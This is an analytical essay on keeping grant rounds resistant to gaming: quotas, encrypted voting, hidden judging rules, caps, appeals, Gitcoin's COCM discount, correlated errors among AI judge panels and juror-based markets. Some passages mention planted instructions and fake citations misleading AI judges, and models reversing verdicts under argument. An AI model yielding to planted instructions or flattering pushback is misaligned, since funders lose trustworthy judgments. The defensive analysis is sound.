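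Quotas limit submissions without charging a fee. On 1 October 2026, the research repository arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, hoping that people would send only their best work. *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (Lawford, 2026) compares quotas with fees that lead to the same number of submissions. Suppose each author has ten manuscripts, with values spread randomly between 0 and 1, and reviewers can read an average of two per author. Under a quota, authors send their best two, which average 0.86. A fee that deters everyone equally raises the average slightly, to 0.90, because an author with four excellent papers can submit all four and an author with none can submit nothing.

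The fee loses this advantage when it hurts some authors more than others. If each author has eight manuscripts and half the authors are twice as sensitive to the fee, then keeping submissions at an average of two per author requires a fee so high that the sensitive half submit nothing and the rest submit four each. The average value falls to 0.75, compared with 0.83 under a quota. Lawford shows that this problem gets worse as writing gets easier, because the fee has to rise when people have more papers to send.

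Lawford assumes that authors can rank their own work. Some evidence supports this. At one large machine-learning conference, authors' rankings of their own papers predicted later citations better than reviewers' scores did. But an applicant who wants to game an AI judge will choose the project they expect the model to score highest, which may not be their best.

Applicants can also put more into each submission. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that if the number of submissions is limited, people who use AI will make each one denser, and the total reading can still exceed what reviewers can manage. A model can read these applications quickly, but a person who has to check its verdicts can't.

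### Secret ballots

Buying votes is risky if the buyer can't tell whether the seller delivered. Gitcoin applied this principle in 2024 by running quadratic funding rounds with MACI (Minimal Anti-Collusion Infrastructure), an encrypted voting system. Voters encrypt their choices so that only the round's operator can read them. The operator counts the votes and publishes the totals with a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone confirm the count without seeing individual votes. Voters can change their votes until the deadline, so a bribed voter can show the briber one vote and later replace it.

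Secret voting would also frustrate airdrop farmers, as DoraHacks noted in 2021, because a project can't reward its donors with tokens if it can't see who they are. But voters have to trust the operator, who can read the votes.

Gitcoin's *Analyzing MACI in Zuzalu’s Second Set of QF Rounds* compares these rounds with public ones held earlier that year for the same community, Zuzalu. If bribery had fallen, donations should have become more varied. In the technology round, a measure of the daily variety in donation amounts rose from 1.25 to 1.73, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the events rounds, it fell from 1.87 to 1.79 in one and 1.48 in the other. Pairs of donors were about as similar as before in the technology round, and more similar in one of the events rounds. The increased similarity could be innocent, since people may support only the event planned for their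 own city.

There were far fewer accusations that projects had offered kickbacks. Gitcoin suggests clearer rules about acceptable behaviour may have helped. Secrecy could also have reduced the accusations without reducing the kickbacks, because accusers could no longer look up who had donated to whom.

Encryption also doesn't stop friends from agreeing to support each other. Gitcoin describes a cruder attack, in which a project owner pays people to film themselves voting in the last half hour. The voters could still change their votes afterwards, but most might not bother. In 2025 Gitcoin used MACI and Passport together in a round for privacy projects, which drew 7,427 votes. The organisers acknowledged that a large, organised community could still have swung the result, and they didn't know whether one had.

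An AI judge has no vote to sell, so a secret ballot would have nobody to protect from pressure. Encrypting the judge's scores would only make them harder to audit. Secret ballots could still be useful where people review the judge's work, as in the Regen Coordination round. If the reviewers' scores were secret, an applicant who bribed one of them couldn't verify that the bribe had worked.

### Secret rules

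MACI hides the votes but leaves the counting rule public, so outsiders can check the result. Keeping the judge's prompt secret hides the rule itself, much as Gitcoin used to squelch accounts by secret methods.

Gitcoin kept those methods secret because they worked only as long as attackers didn't know them. It still asked its stewards to approve the results, for example by confirming in a 2023 round that the payouts and its decisions about which accounts to squelch were correct and fair. By GG19 it calculated that secret squelching would improve the results by only 5% to 20%, and stopped doing it, relying instead on Passport and COCM, its discount for similar donors. Gitcoin later said the change had made the results easier to check and the payouts faster, and let other organisers use the same defences.

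Some secrecy remained. One participant in GG20 called Passport's new model a "third-party black-box", but still preferred it to collecting stamps by hand.

Hiding a rule can also make decisions worse. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, study a bank that approves or rejects loan applicants who can change their applications to suit its rule. They define the price of opacity as

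price of opacity = error rate when applicants must guess the rule − error rate when they know it

Hiding the cut-off for a grant can exclude many projects that the funder wants to support. Suppose a funder wants to support every project with a quality of at least 5 out of 10. Applicants can raise their scores by up to 2 points through polishing, so the funder sets the cut-off at 7. If it publishes the cut-off, every applicant with a quality of 5 or more can polish their application up to 7 and get a grant, and nobody else can reach it. Now suppose the funder hides the cut-off and applicants guess that it is 6.8. They polish only that far, so the funder rejects every project with a quality between 5 and 7, even though the guess was only 0.2 too low.

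Ghalme and colleagues show that secrecy can also reduce the bank's errors, when applicants' wrong guesses happen to correct its mistakes. Applicants who know they are guessing might also aim higher to be safe, and in a round that pays by score, falling slightly short would reduce their payout only a little. Another harm seems more likely in grant rounds. In the paper's experiments with data on real loan requests, secrecy hurt people with few social connections the most, because they had fewer examples from which to learn the rule. In a grant round, those people would be newcomers who don't know any past winners.

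Two other theoretical papers examine judges whose rules change over time. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) finds that hiding random choices helps against an opponent who only wants the judge to fail. When applicants want approval and respond predictably, revealing those choices works better because the judge can steer what applicants do. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025), applicants can't see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of past ones. Secrecy can then multiply the worst-case bound on the judge's mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), where γ reflects how much weight old rules keep. If γ is 0.9, the bound is 10 times larger, though an actual judge might do much better.

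These results support publishing a rule that already withstands gaming. Ghalme and colleagues compare secret and public versions of a rule designed with gaming in mind, and few AI judges are designed that way. If a judge gives an extra point for a fake citation, publishing its prompt won't fix the flaw and may help people find it.

A funder can therefore publish the criteria and their weights, which tell honest applicants what to write about. It can keep secret the exact wording of the prompt and of any filter for planted instructions, which would mostly help someone rehearse an attack. Secrecy should make rehearsal less useful, since a different template can greatly change how easily a model is misled. But an insider can leak the wording, and applicants can learn from the scores. Ghalme and colleagues quote earlier work by Hardt and others, which warns that "secrecy is not a robust solution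 to the problem".

The funder could also keep the prompt secret only while applications are open. Before the round, it can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the prompt, a short code that changes if anyone alters a word. When it releases the prompt after the payouts, anyone can check that it matches the fingerprint. This protects against an insider who rewrites the rules to favour a friend after seeing the applications.

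### Payout caps

Payout caps limit losses even when nobody detects the attack. In GG19, Gitcoin capped each project at 7.42% of the pool in two rounds and at 10% in the third. Each pool was $200,000, so a single project could take at most $14,840 or $20,000, depending on the round, even if all its donors were fake. Caps work equally well with an AI judge, because they apply whatever the score and however the applicant obtained it.

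A cap limits the loss per project, but a cheat can enter more than one project. Under a 10% cap, ten successful fakes can empty the pool. The 33 projects in round 15's sybil ring had attracted only about $7,600 each on average, well below GG19's caps. A cap per owner would be stricter, but the funder would have to know who owns each project, which is another use for identity checks.

Caps also reduce payouts to excellent projects. In GG23, at least 11 projects reached a cap of $20,000 or $10,000, depending on the round. They included OpenZeppelin, which maintains widely used code for smart contracts, and a news site about crypto fraud and failures. Each received $20,000, even though one may have had much more support than the other. Passport, whose model determined which donors counted in the round, also reached a cap. There is no sign that it favoured its own supporters, but the cap limited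 what it could have gained by doing so.

A payout cap adds little where AI scores already produce similar payouts, as in the Regen Coordination round. Deceiving the judge there could have gained less than $3,000 per application in most cases. The larger risk was that someone would repeat the deception across many applications. A funder can limit that loss by capping the share of the pool that depends on the judge. Half of Regen Coordination's matching would still have followed donations even if its judge had failed completely.

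### Investigations and appeals

In Gitcoin's round 14, seven people reviewed about 1,100 projects for $10,260. Each review cost $3.30 and each project got 2.7 reviews on average, so screening a project cost about $9. Gitcoin added a bonus for careful reviewers and reported that quality rose while the cost per review fell by 39%.

The separate, deeper investigations cost about $7,000 and saved an estimated $80,000 in matching funds. Gitcoin does not explain how it estimated the savings, but the work would have lost money only if the estimate was more than ten times too high. The investigators also found projects that had qualified in rounds 8 to 11 and had since changed their purpose or broken the rules, so approving a project once was not enough.

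Screening every application would become too expensive if applications were easy to produce in bulk. At $9 each, screening 20,000 applications would cost about $180,000, more than the $100,000 pool in the earlier example. An AI judge can make the first selection, so that people look for fraud only among the likely winners. Screening 200 projects in line for payment would cost $1,800, and the funder could afford to investigate the most suspicious ones thoroughly.

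This works only if the funder investigates before it pays. DoraHacks introduced a grace period after each round for checking projects' identities and analysing the votes. Mathildadv.eth's *GG23 Pre-Ratification Proposal* asked Gitcoin's community to approve the funds in advance but kept a week for public comment between the results and the payouts. Gitcoin removed two projects from the matching for offering donors something in return. The forum user who alleged that projects were recycling money posted in the same discussion, after using public payment records to trace the money. Secret ballots would have hidden some of that evidence, so a funder that adopts them gives up some help from outsiders.

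Investigations catch projects that should not have been paid, and appeals help those wrongly turned away. Gitcoin handled about 42 appeals in round 14. It denied 22, approved 10 and transferred 10 to the organisers of other rounds, so it reversed its decision in 31% of the 32 appeals it decided itself. The error rate for all projects may have been much lower, because applicants with a good case are more likely to appeal. Gitcoin settled most appeals within a few days, and the slowest part was collecting enough votes from its own team.

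A person should decide appeals against an AI judge, since models often reverse their verdicts when someone argues with them. That could take a lot of people, because about 4% of the projects in round 14 appealed, and the same rate among 20,000 applications would produce roughly 760 cases. The rate could be higher if applicants use AI to write their appeals. A funder could ask for a small deposit and return it if the appeal succeeds or the applicant had a reasonable case. It would also need to announce the deadline clearly. Gitcoin planned to hear appeals halfway through GG19 but didn't make the timing clear, and requests came in sporadically.

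## Can discounts for similar donors be applied to similar judges?

Since 2023, Gitcoin's other main defence has been COCM, its discount for donors who support the same projects. Gitcoin can apply it without knowing whether those donors are fake wallets, partners in a deal or friends. A panel of AI judges has a comparable problem, because several models that make the same mistake can outvote one that doesn't. A funder might want to discount similar judges too.

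### Pairwise matching

In *Pairwise coordination subsidies*, Buterin multiplies the subsidy for each pair of donors, 2√cᵢ√cⱼ, by a factor

k = M ÷ (M + T)

T measures how much the two donors overlap. It is the product of the square roots of their donations to a project, summed over every project they both support. The organiser chooses M, and a smaller M means a harsher discount. Two partners can't extract more than 2M, however much they give to a sham project.

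The discount is much weaker against one person with many wallets. Suppose M is 10 and someone gives a project $100, split evenly among their wallets. With two wallets, the discount cuts the subsidy from $100 to $17. With ten, it cuts the subsidy from $900 to $450, and with a hundred, only from $9,900 to $9,000. With more wallets, each one gives less, so each pair looks less coordinated. In 2023, Miller and colleagues reported that pairwise matching failed their technical test of collusion resistance.

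A participant in the discussion of Buterin's proposal described another way around it, in which two conspirators each persuade strangers to fund a sham project but don't donate to the same one themselves. Buterin doubted that any funding rule could prevent this, because a project that has tricked a thousand people looks the same as one that a thousand people need.

### How COCM works

COCM compares groups of donors instead of individual pairs. Miller and colleagues describe the version in which each project defines a group:

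1. Put everyone who donated to a project in that project's group.
2. Give each donor a weight in each of their groups, equal to the share of their money that went to that project.
3. To work out the subsidy for project P, take two groups. Add up the weighted donations to P from people in the first group but not the second, and call the total G. Then do the same for people in the second group but not the first, and call it H.
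4. Repeat for every pair of groups, in both orders, and add up the square roots:

subsidy = sum of √(G × H)

Suppose two people each give $20 to P. This table shows how their other donations affect P's raw subsidy, with M set to 20 for pairwise matching:

| The two donors' other donations | Plain quadratic funding | Pairwise matching | COCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 each to the same project | $40 | $13 | $0 |
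| $10 each to the same project and $10 each to different ones | $40 | $16 | $10 |
| $20 each to different projects | $40 | $20 | $20 |
| None | $40 | $20 | $0 |

In the third row, each donor has half their weight in P's group and half in the group of the other project they support. These two other groups have no members in common, so G and H are each 20 × ½ = $10. The square root of 10 × 10 is 10, which counts twice because the pair of groups comes up in both orders. In the first row, the donors belong to exactly the same groups, so G and H are always zero.

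The last row shows that people who give only to P attract no matching under this formula. P's own group can't earn P anything, because that would require a donor to P who isn't in the group.

The weights stop a cheap attack that worked against an earlier version, which put two donors in different groups if their lists of projects differed at all. Fake wallets could look unrelated by sending small sums to different projects. With the weights, a wallet that gives $20 to P and $1 elsewhere counts for only 95 cents. To count for $10, it has to give $20 elsewhere. Ten wallets that each did this with a different project would still earn P a raw subsidy of $900, but their owner would have given $200 to other projects. A ring that also owns those projects would get that money back.

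GG20's version also counted indirect connections. In *Updates to Cluster Mapping / Matching*, Joel_m describes a random walk similar to PageRank's. It starts at a donor, moves to a project they support, then to another of that project's donors, and then to a project the second donor supports. The chance of ending at a given project measures how closely the first donor is connected to that project's supporters. If many of a project's donors are similar by this measure, its matching shrinks.

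### How well does it work?

Joel_m and umarkhaneth simulated attacks using data from a technology round for the Zuzalu community, which had just over 4,000 donors. For each project, they split the donations of the ten largest donors among up to 100 new wallets per donor, without adding money. Under COCM, even 1,000 extra wallets gained a project at most 0.2 percentage points of the funding. In a pool of $200,000, that would be $400, so the attack would lose money if each wallet cost more than 40 cents.

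They tried many other ways of creating fake wallets, but warn that an attacker might find a better one.

They also recalculated GG19's payouts. Compared with plain quadratic funding and Passport's stamps, COCM moved 180,234 DAI between projects, about 30% of the pool. Adding Passport's model of wallet histories raised this by 26%, to 227,453 DAI. The post gives the increase as 20%, perhaps because the added money is about a fifth of the new total. The two methods mostly moved money in the same direction, which is some evidence that both detect the same problem.

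Gitcoin reported that COCM cut matching for the most suspicious projects in GG19 by up to 85%, but Gitcoin itself had judged which projects were suspicious. Giveth, a crypto donation platform, used COCM when it ran two of Gitcoin's GG24 rounds in October 2025. It also searched by hand for sybils that had passed the identity checks, and found that removing them made no practical difference to the payouts. COCM may already have neutralised them, or Giveth may have missed the sybils that did affect the payouts.

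Miller and colleagues simulated 25 people in five groups to test whether COCM spends money well when donors care about each other. The people adjusted their donations to a single project until nobody wanted to change. COCM came at least as close to the greatest total benefit as plain quadratic funding did, even when people cared as much about outsiders as about their own group. But the simulation had no fake donors and no limit on the subsidy, so it can't show how well COCM divides a fixed pool.

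All eight round managers interviewed for the paper thought COCM distributed money better than plain quadratic funding. The interviewers had designed COCM, though, and one had worked part-time for Gitcoin. By the time of the paper, 32 of Gitcoin's 38 rounds since late 2023 had used COCM, alone or blended with quadratic funding. Half of the managers worried that people now had less reason to take part. One objected that donors who had independently watched the same projects deliver, round after round, "start getting penalized" for agreeing.

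### What did project owners complain about?

After asking influencers to promote it on the last day, WalletX had the most donors and the most donations in its GG20 round, but came second in matching funds. BerryLab ranked 20th in its round by both number and value of contributions, but 46th by matching funds. In the discussion below Gitcoin's *GG20 Program Round Matching Results*, one participant called the results "noisy" because doing well during the round no longer seemed to predict the payout.

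Gitcoin told WalletX that COCM favours people who donate to more than one project, so newcomers who supported only WalletX may have added little. It published the similarity scores and offered to adjust COCM to reward popularity more, but said it had to balance this against sybil resistance and the burden of identity checks. Publishing the scores helps project owners understand a result afterwards, but they still can't predict it during the round because it depends on what else their donors support.

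The owner who received 46 suspicious bulk donations thought they might have reduced the project's match from about $1,900 to $540. Most of the wallets had the top score from Passport's model, so the identity check would not have removed them. Gitcoin said it wanted to investigate whether the project would have received more matching funds with fewer donations.

Under the published formula, an extra donation can't lower a project's raw subsidy, because a new donor doesn't change which groups the existing donors belong to. But if the donating wallets raise other projects' subsidies by more, the project's share of a fixed pool shrinks. GG20's random walk could do further harm, because wallets that give to 100 projects connect those projects' real donors to each other.

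### How much does a panel of similar judges add?

In the discussion of pairwise matching, another participant suggested applying it to votes, so that two people whose past votes were correlated would have less influence. *A Case Study in Plural Governance Design* (Miller, Kanich and Weyl, 2024) also proposes COCM as a model for public decisions generally. The first question in applying the idea to AI judges is how much each extra judge improves the panel.

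Suppose m judges score a project, and each score is the project's true quality plus an error. The errors all have the same variance, and each pair has correlation r. The variance of the panel's average is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, divided by m². As a share of one judge's error variance, that is

(1 + (m − 1)r) ÷ m

| Judges | r = 0 | r = 0.39 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
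| 2 | 50% | 70% | 80% |
| 5 | 20% | 51% | 68% |
| 9 | 11% | 46% | 64% |
| 100 | 1% | 40% | 60% |

If r is 0.6, the average score of five judges has 68% of the variance of a single judge's score, so the typical error falls by only about 18%. Adding more judges can't reduce the variance below 60%. With the two models that reviewed each project in the Regen Coordination round, it would have been 80%.

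### How often do different models make the same mistake?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had guessed at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

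In the paper's closest test to grant review, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. Any two models' errors, measured against a human rating, typically had a correlation of about 0.65. This probably overstates how much the models err together, because if the human rating is two points too low, models that are all correct will all appear to be two points too high.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reduced that problem by using the majority answer of 100 people as the correct one. Nine models from seven developers answered 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so by the formula above the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time,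 compared with about 0.02% for independent judges with the same error rates.

A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best single voter. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often still produced a wrong answer.

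These tests used questions with fixed answers, so the results may not apply to grant scores. Kohli's judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are no longer leading models, but newer models may not solve the problem if more accurate models make more similar errors. Attacks can increase or reduce the overlap in judges' errors. Planted instructions often mislead only some models, while fake citations swayed every text-writing judge that Subramanian tested.

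### Would choosing or weighting judges differently help?

A funder might expect models from different developers to make different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why this helps less than it seems. If two judges each accept a share p of false claims, and their errors have correlation r, the share that both accept is

p² + r × p(1 − p)

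If each judge accepts 20% of false claims, both would accept 4% if their errors were independent and 9.8% if the correlation between their errors (r) is 0.36. Reducing r to 0.26 would lower this to 8.2%. Reducing each judge's error rate to 15% would help more, lowering it to 6.8% with r still at 0.36.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models, using simple classifiers to read each model's judgment from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families instead of the same family reduced the correlation between them from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

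The closest equivalent to COCM would be to keep the whole panel and give similar judges less weight. Suppose two of three judges have errors with a correlation of 0.6, and the third judge's errors are unrelated to theirs. The error variance of a simple average is 46.7% of a single judge's. The best possible weights, 28% for each of the similar judges and 44% for the third, reduce it to 44.4%. So even a funder who knows the correlations exactly gains little accuracy, and bad estimates of them can easily lose more than good ones would gain.

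Discounting similar judges gains nothing if every pair is equally correlated, because equal weights are already the best. In Kohli's panel, errors had an average correlation of about 0.44 for models from the same developer and 0.39 for models from different developers, so a discount for sharing a developer would have made little difference. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60.

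Kohli also used known answers to choose weights that would minimise the judges' shared errors. On one benchmark, these weights closed 21% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved, but on another they did worse than a simple majority vote.

### When agreement means the judges are right

Donors and judges agree for different reasons. Donors say what they want, and Buterin argues that close-knit groups of donors should be discounted because they need the subsidy less. Judges all estimate the same thing, so good ones should agree.

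Suppose five judges give a project 8, 8, 8, 5 and 3. The average is 6.4. If the funder discounts the three matching scores by counting them as one, the average falls to 5.3. If the project deserves a 4 and the three judges were all impressed by a long application, the discount reduces the error from 2.4 points to 1.3. But if it deserves an 8 and the other two judges were careless, the discount increases the error from 1.6 points to 2.7. The scores are the same in both cases, so the funder can't tell from them whether to apply the discount.

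The statistics of a whole round have the same ambiguity. Sunkavalli (2026), in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*, models each score as true quality plus an error the judges share plus an error of the judge's own. The covariance between two judges is then

variance of true quality + variance of the shared error

A covariance of 4 between two judges' scores could be 3 from quality and 1 from shared error, or the reverse. Discounting correlated scores also gives erratic judges more weight. An insider could gain influence over payouts by adding a judge that disagrees with the others, much as fake wallets gain matching funds by looking different from one another.

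Cases with known answers separate the two, because the funder can subtract the right score and compare only the errors. Here are four invented judges on four such cases:

| Correct score | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Judge 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 9 |

Every judge is off by one point in every case. The scores of judges 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.71, so a discount for agreement would penalise them. But their errors have a correlation of zero, and their average is exactly right in two of the four cases. Judges 3 and 4 make identical errors, so one of them is redundant.

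Four cases are far too few in practice. Kohli's estimate of how many independent votes the panel was worth stabilised after about 200 questions, four times the number of projects in the Regen Coordination round. A funder could use applications from past rounds, but only if it trusts the scores they received. If the human reviewers who set those scores also favoured long applications, subtracting their scores from the AI judges' scores would hide the bias. Kohli avoided one newer benchmark because AI models had helped to produce some of its "correct" answers.

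Sunkavalli proposes a way to estimate how much such reference scores share the judges' errors, using at least two judges and two sets of reference scores. So far it has worked only in simulations. Both real panels tested, one of people and one of models, failed a preliminary check of the method's assumptions. Sunkavalli also advises against using the method when every judge gets the same prompt template, because the template can create a shared error that the method can't detect. A funder might well use the same template for every judge to treat applicants equally.

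Human labels can be wrong as well. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) took the 12 mistakes a decision model made most confidently on each of several rubric-based benchmarks. On all but one benchmark, language-model judges repeated at least 30 of a possible 36. The judges may have followed the rubric correctly where the human labels departed from it. That doesn't explain every case, because doctors had been unanimous on 11 of the 12 cases from a medical benchmark.

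*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate quality from shared biases, such as a preference for long answers, without using known correct answers. Its method looks for patterns shared by several judges' scores and normally assumes that the strongest one is quality. Across 12 benchmarks, it reduced errors by up to 26.8% compared with other ways of combining scores. Kohli doubts that any method of combining such similar judges can recover much.

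It is risky to assume in a grant round that the strongest pattern reflects quality. If most projects are about equally good but some applicants write much better for the judges, the strongest pattern could reflect polish, and the method would reward it. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated examples to identify quality when the assumption may not hold.

Gorbett and colleagues offer a limited check for shared errors that needs no human ratings. A funder gives two judges a pair of opposite claims, such as that a project's downloads rose last year and that they fell. At least one claim must be false, so if both judges accept both claims, they have made a shared error, even if the funder doesn't know which claim is false. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, the funder can't tell them from two judges who are right. When the researchers adjusted the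 models' written answers to remove a general tendency to say yes, the check caught between 30% and 78% of shared errors.

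## Can competing models and human spot checks resist gaming?

The funder chooses the models on a panel of AI judges. Vitalik Buterin, who warned against letting an AI hand out money, would instead let anyone enter a model. He would reward the models that best predict human judges' decisions.

The proposal is part of what he calls "info finance". Marginal Revolution's *Info Finance* (2024) quotes his definition, which is to start with a fact you want to know and then design a market to get it from the participants. In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose value depends on a later result. If a contract that pays $1 when a candidate wins costs 60 cents, the price implies a 60% chance of winning. Anyone who thinks the price is wrong can make money by correcting it, and everyone else can read the forecast for free.

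Grants don't fit this easily, because no later event reveals what a project was worth and few people will study a market in one small grant. *From prediction markets to info finance*, Buterin's essay as reposted by Coinlive, addresses both problems. It proposes that traders can predict the verdicts of trusted people who judge only some of the cases. AI models can do the trading, because using them to research a question can be worthwhile even for a tiny profit. Blockworks argued that a market with little money and no way to discover the truth can't produce good forecasts, though it allowed that AI might change this.

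### From a contest to a market

The main trial of the idea is Deep Funding, which divides credit among open-source projects and the software they depend on. Few people could say what percentage of Ethereum's success a code library deserves, but a juror can say which of two libraries contributed more. Gitcoin's *Deep Funding (AI-PGF)* (2026) describes the original design:

1. The organisers map which projects depend on which others.
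2. Anyone can enter a model that gives every link a weight, meaning a share of the credit.
3. Human jurors compare a random sample of projects.
4. The organisers choose the model, or a blend of models, that best fits the jurors' answers, and pay projects according to its weights.

Buterin provided $250,000 for the first contest. Projects were to get $170,000, the best model $40,000 and open-source entries the other $40,000.

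A contest gives people a reason to enter many models and collect the prize for whichever comes closest. Partly for this reason, *Deep Funding*, by Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta, proposed a market in which every extra prediction costs money. Traders can also limit their bets to projects they know, while contest entrants had to weight all of them.

In late 2025 the organisers tried both a contest and a prediction market on the same 45 code repositories. The contest drew 30 entries, and the organisers used the winner's weights to divide funds among the repositories. In the market, traders bet more than $10,000 on their predictions. *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* reports that of ten model builders who received a subsidy to trade, five made a profit and three made a small loss.

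Gitcoin then gave the method $350,000 to allocate in its next round, GG24. The organisers kept 44 of the trial's repositories and had the winning model pick 80 more from 201 candidates. They removed 27 of these because they were inactive or were apps instead of infrastructure, then added Deep Funding's own repository, for a total of 98. The winning model's weights became the market's opening prices.

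Traders set each project's share of the pool, its "originality" (the part of that share it keeps), and how the rest is divided among its dependencies. In the organisers' example, a project with a 10% share is due $35,000. If its originality is 80%, it keeps $28,000 and its dependencies split the other $7,000.

The organisers planned to close the market when Gitcoin's next round, GG25, ended, then publish the jurors' evaluations, settle the bets and fix the payouts. It is unclear whether any of this has happened. The forum thread for GG24's model builders was still active in late November 2026, according to Gitcoin's forum index.

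### How good are the jurors?

In the first contest, 51 jurors made 611 comparisons between December 2024 and March 2025. Thirty jurors compared Ethereum's core projects, most of which are important. The other 21 compared the libraries those projects use, which range from essential code to minor utilities. When two jurors judged the same pair, they agreed 63% of the time on core projects and 89% of the time on libraries.

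Tossing coins would produce 50% agreement. The two percentages come from only 60 and 28 pairs, so each has a margin of error of about 12 points. Agreement on the core projects may therefore have been barely better than chance.

These figures also give a rough idea of how often one juror is right. If each pair has a correct answer, and each juror finds it independently with probability q, then

chance that two jurors agree = q² + (1 − q)²

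Agreement of 63% implies that juror accuracy, q, is about 75%, and agreement of 89% implies about 94%. Even a perfect model would therefore fail about a quarter of single-juror checks on close pairs. If jurors share a bias, such as a preference for famous projects, they agree more often than their accuracy alone would produce, so the true values of q are lower.

Jurors also had to say how many times more valuable the better project was. *Lessons from Building Verdict*, by Allan Niemerg, who built the jurors' new voting tool, reports that they exaggerated. The median answer in the trial data was 5 times, but the weights that best fitted all the answers implied a median of only 1.8 times. One juror rated Solidity, Ethereum's main programming language, 999 times as valuable as the coding tool Remix. Combined with the other answers, that vote gave Solidity about a quarter of all the funding,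 and the juror couldn't see this.

The organisers kept the multiplier anyway. They feared that if jurors only picked winners, payouts would become too equal and owners could gain by splitting a project into several repositories.

Recruiting jurors was harder than improving the tool. Buterin publicised the tool's launch in December 2025, but about three months later only roughly 20 people had completed the whole process. Most of the data came from personal requests, and the best data came from sessions where an organiser sat down with a software maintainer.

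### Forecasting a payout

In GG23, Gitcoin tested models on how well they forecast the round's own payouts, so it didn't need jurors to score them. Builders had 36 hours between the end of applications and the start of donations to predict how $1.5 million would be divided. Mehta's *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective* reports 11 valid entries. The best, by David Gasquez, had an error of 0.016, and the worst had an error of 0.034. The contest platform's technology chief estimated that random guessing would have an error of about 0.04.

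The error is a root mean square, the square root of the average squared miss, so large misses count most. It can't easily be converted into dollars. If it were a share of the full $1.5 million, 0.016 would mean a typical miss of $24,000, more than the $20,000 that capped projects received in GG23's quadratic rounds. Random guessing is also a weak baseline, and a better test would compare the models with a simple rule, such as giving each returning project its previous share.

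The larger difficulty is that a payout doesn't measure merit. The leading models relied on the number of contributors, the amount per contributor in past rounds, and how much attention a project attracted online, which are good predictors of a popular vote. Suppose a project deserves $5,000 but has used fake donors to collect $15,000 in every round. A model that forecasts $15,000 again has no error, while one that forecasts the deserved $5,000 is off by $10,000 and may lose the prize.

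Mehta suggests that organisers investigate projects that receive much more than the models predicted. This could expose a new fraud but could miss an old one, because the models learned from data that already includes it. It would also cast suspicion on newcomers who did unexpectedly well.

Mehta also suggests keeping the winning forecast as a substitute payout list. If attackers know the organisers may discard the round's results, they have less reason to spend money on fake donors. They might instead inflate their online popularity before the forecast.

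### When does a spot check deter cheating?

Suppose a cheat gains g if nobody checks, and loses L if somebody does. With a chance p of being checked, the cheat's average profit is (1 − p)g − pL. Cheating therefore doesn't pay when

pL ≥ (1 − p)g

For a gain of $2,000, the penalty has to be at least:

| Share of cases checked | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | $38,000 |
| 10% | $18,000 |
| 25% | $6,000 |
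| 50% | $2,000 |
| 95% | $105 |

If a funder who finds an inflated score merely corrects it, the cheat loses nothing by being caught. The left side of the condition is then zero, and only checking every case will deter a cheat who cares about average profit. Taking a $100 deposit barely helps, since the funder would still have to check more than 95% of cases.

Few people applying for $2,000 could put up $38,000. A ban from future rounds can cost that much to someone who expects to win many more grants, but a cheat who can return under another name loses nothing.

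The formula assumes that checks are always correct. We estimated above that a juror judges a close pair correctly 75% of the time. If a checker catches only 75% of cheats, the penalty at a 5% check rate rises to about $51,300. If the same checker wrongly condemns 25% of the honest applicants they check, one in 80 of all honest applicants has to pay that penalty. Assigning more checkers to each case would reduce the mistakes but leave fewer cases checked.

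Spot checks are better at comparing whole models than at catching a single favour inside one. In the first contest, jurors looked at 144 of about 5,000 libraries. If they chose at random, a builder who raised the weight of a friend's library had a 97% chance that no juror would look at it. Even if a juror did, one bad weight would hardly change the model's overall score, so L was close to zero.

Yeung and colleagues offer a more targeted check, in which anyone who thinks a weight is wrong can pay for jurors to evaluate it. The researchers expect the threat of evaluation alone to deter most manipulation. But paying for an evaluation is itself a public good. If one of GG24's 98 projects raises its share by a percentage point, it gains $3,500 and the others lose an average of $36 each, so none of them has much reason to pay for the check, though a trader with a large bet against the project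 might.

### Fake, bribed and misled jurors

Deep Funding's payouts depend on jurors rather than donor counts, so jurors are the obvious target. In GG24, anybody with an ENS name (a readable name for an Ethereum wallet) could submit evaluations, and one person can register several names. As a safeguard, the organisers had a committee accept only evaluations with strong written reasons, but a language model can produce those too.

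All three committee members had links to projects in the round. One was an organiser of Deep Funding, whose own repository was among the 98. The other two came from the Dev Tools Guild, a group whose repositories the organisers had carried over from the trial. Nothing suggests they misused their position. The organisers called the arrangement a stopgap, acknowledged the committee's "significant power" and asked for advice on its design.

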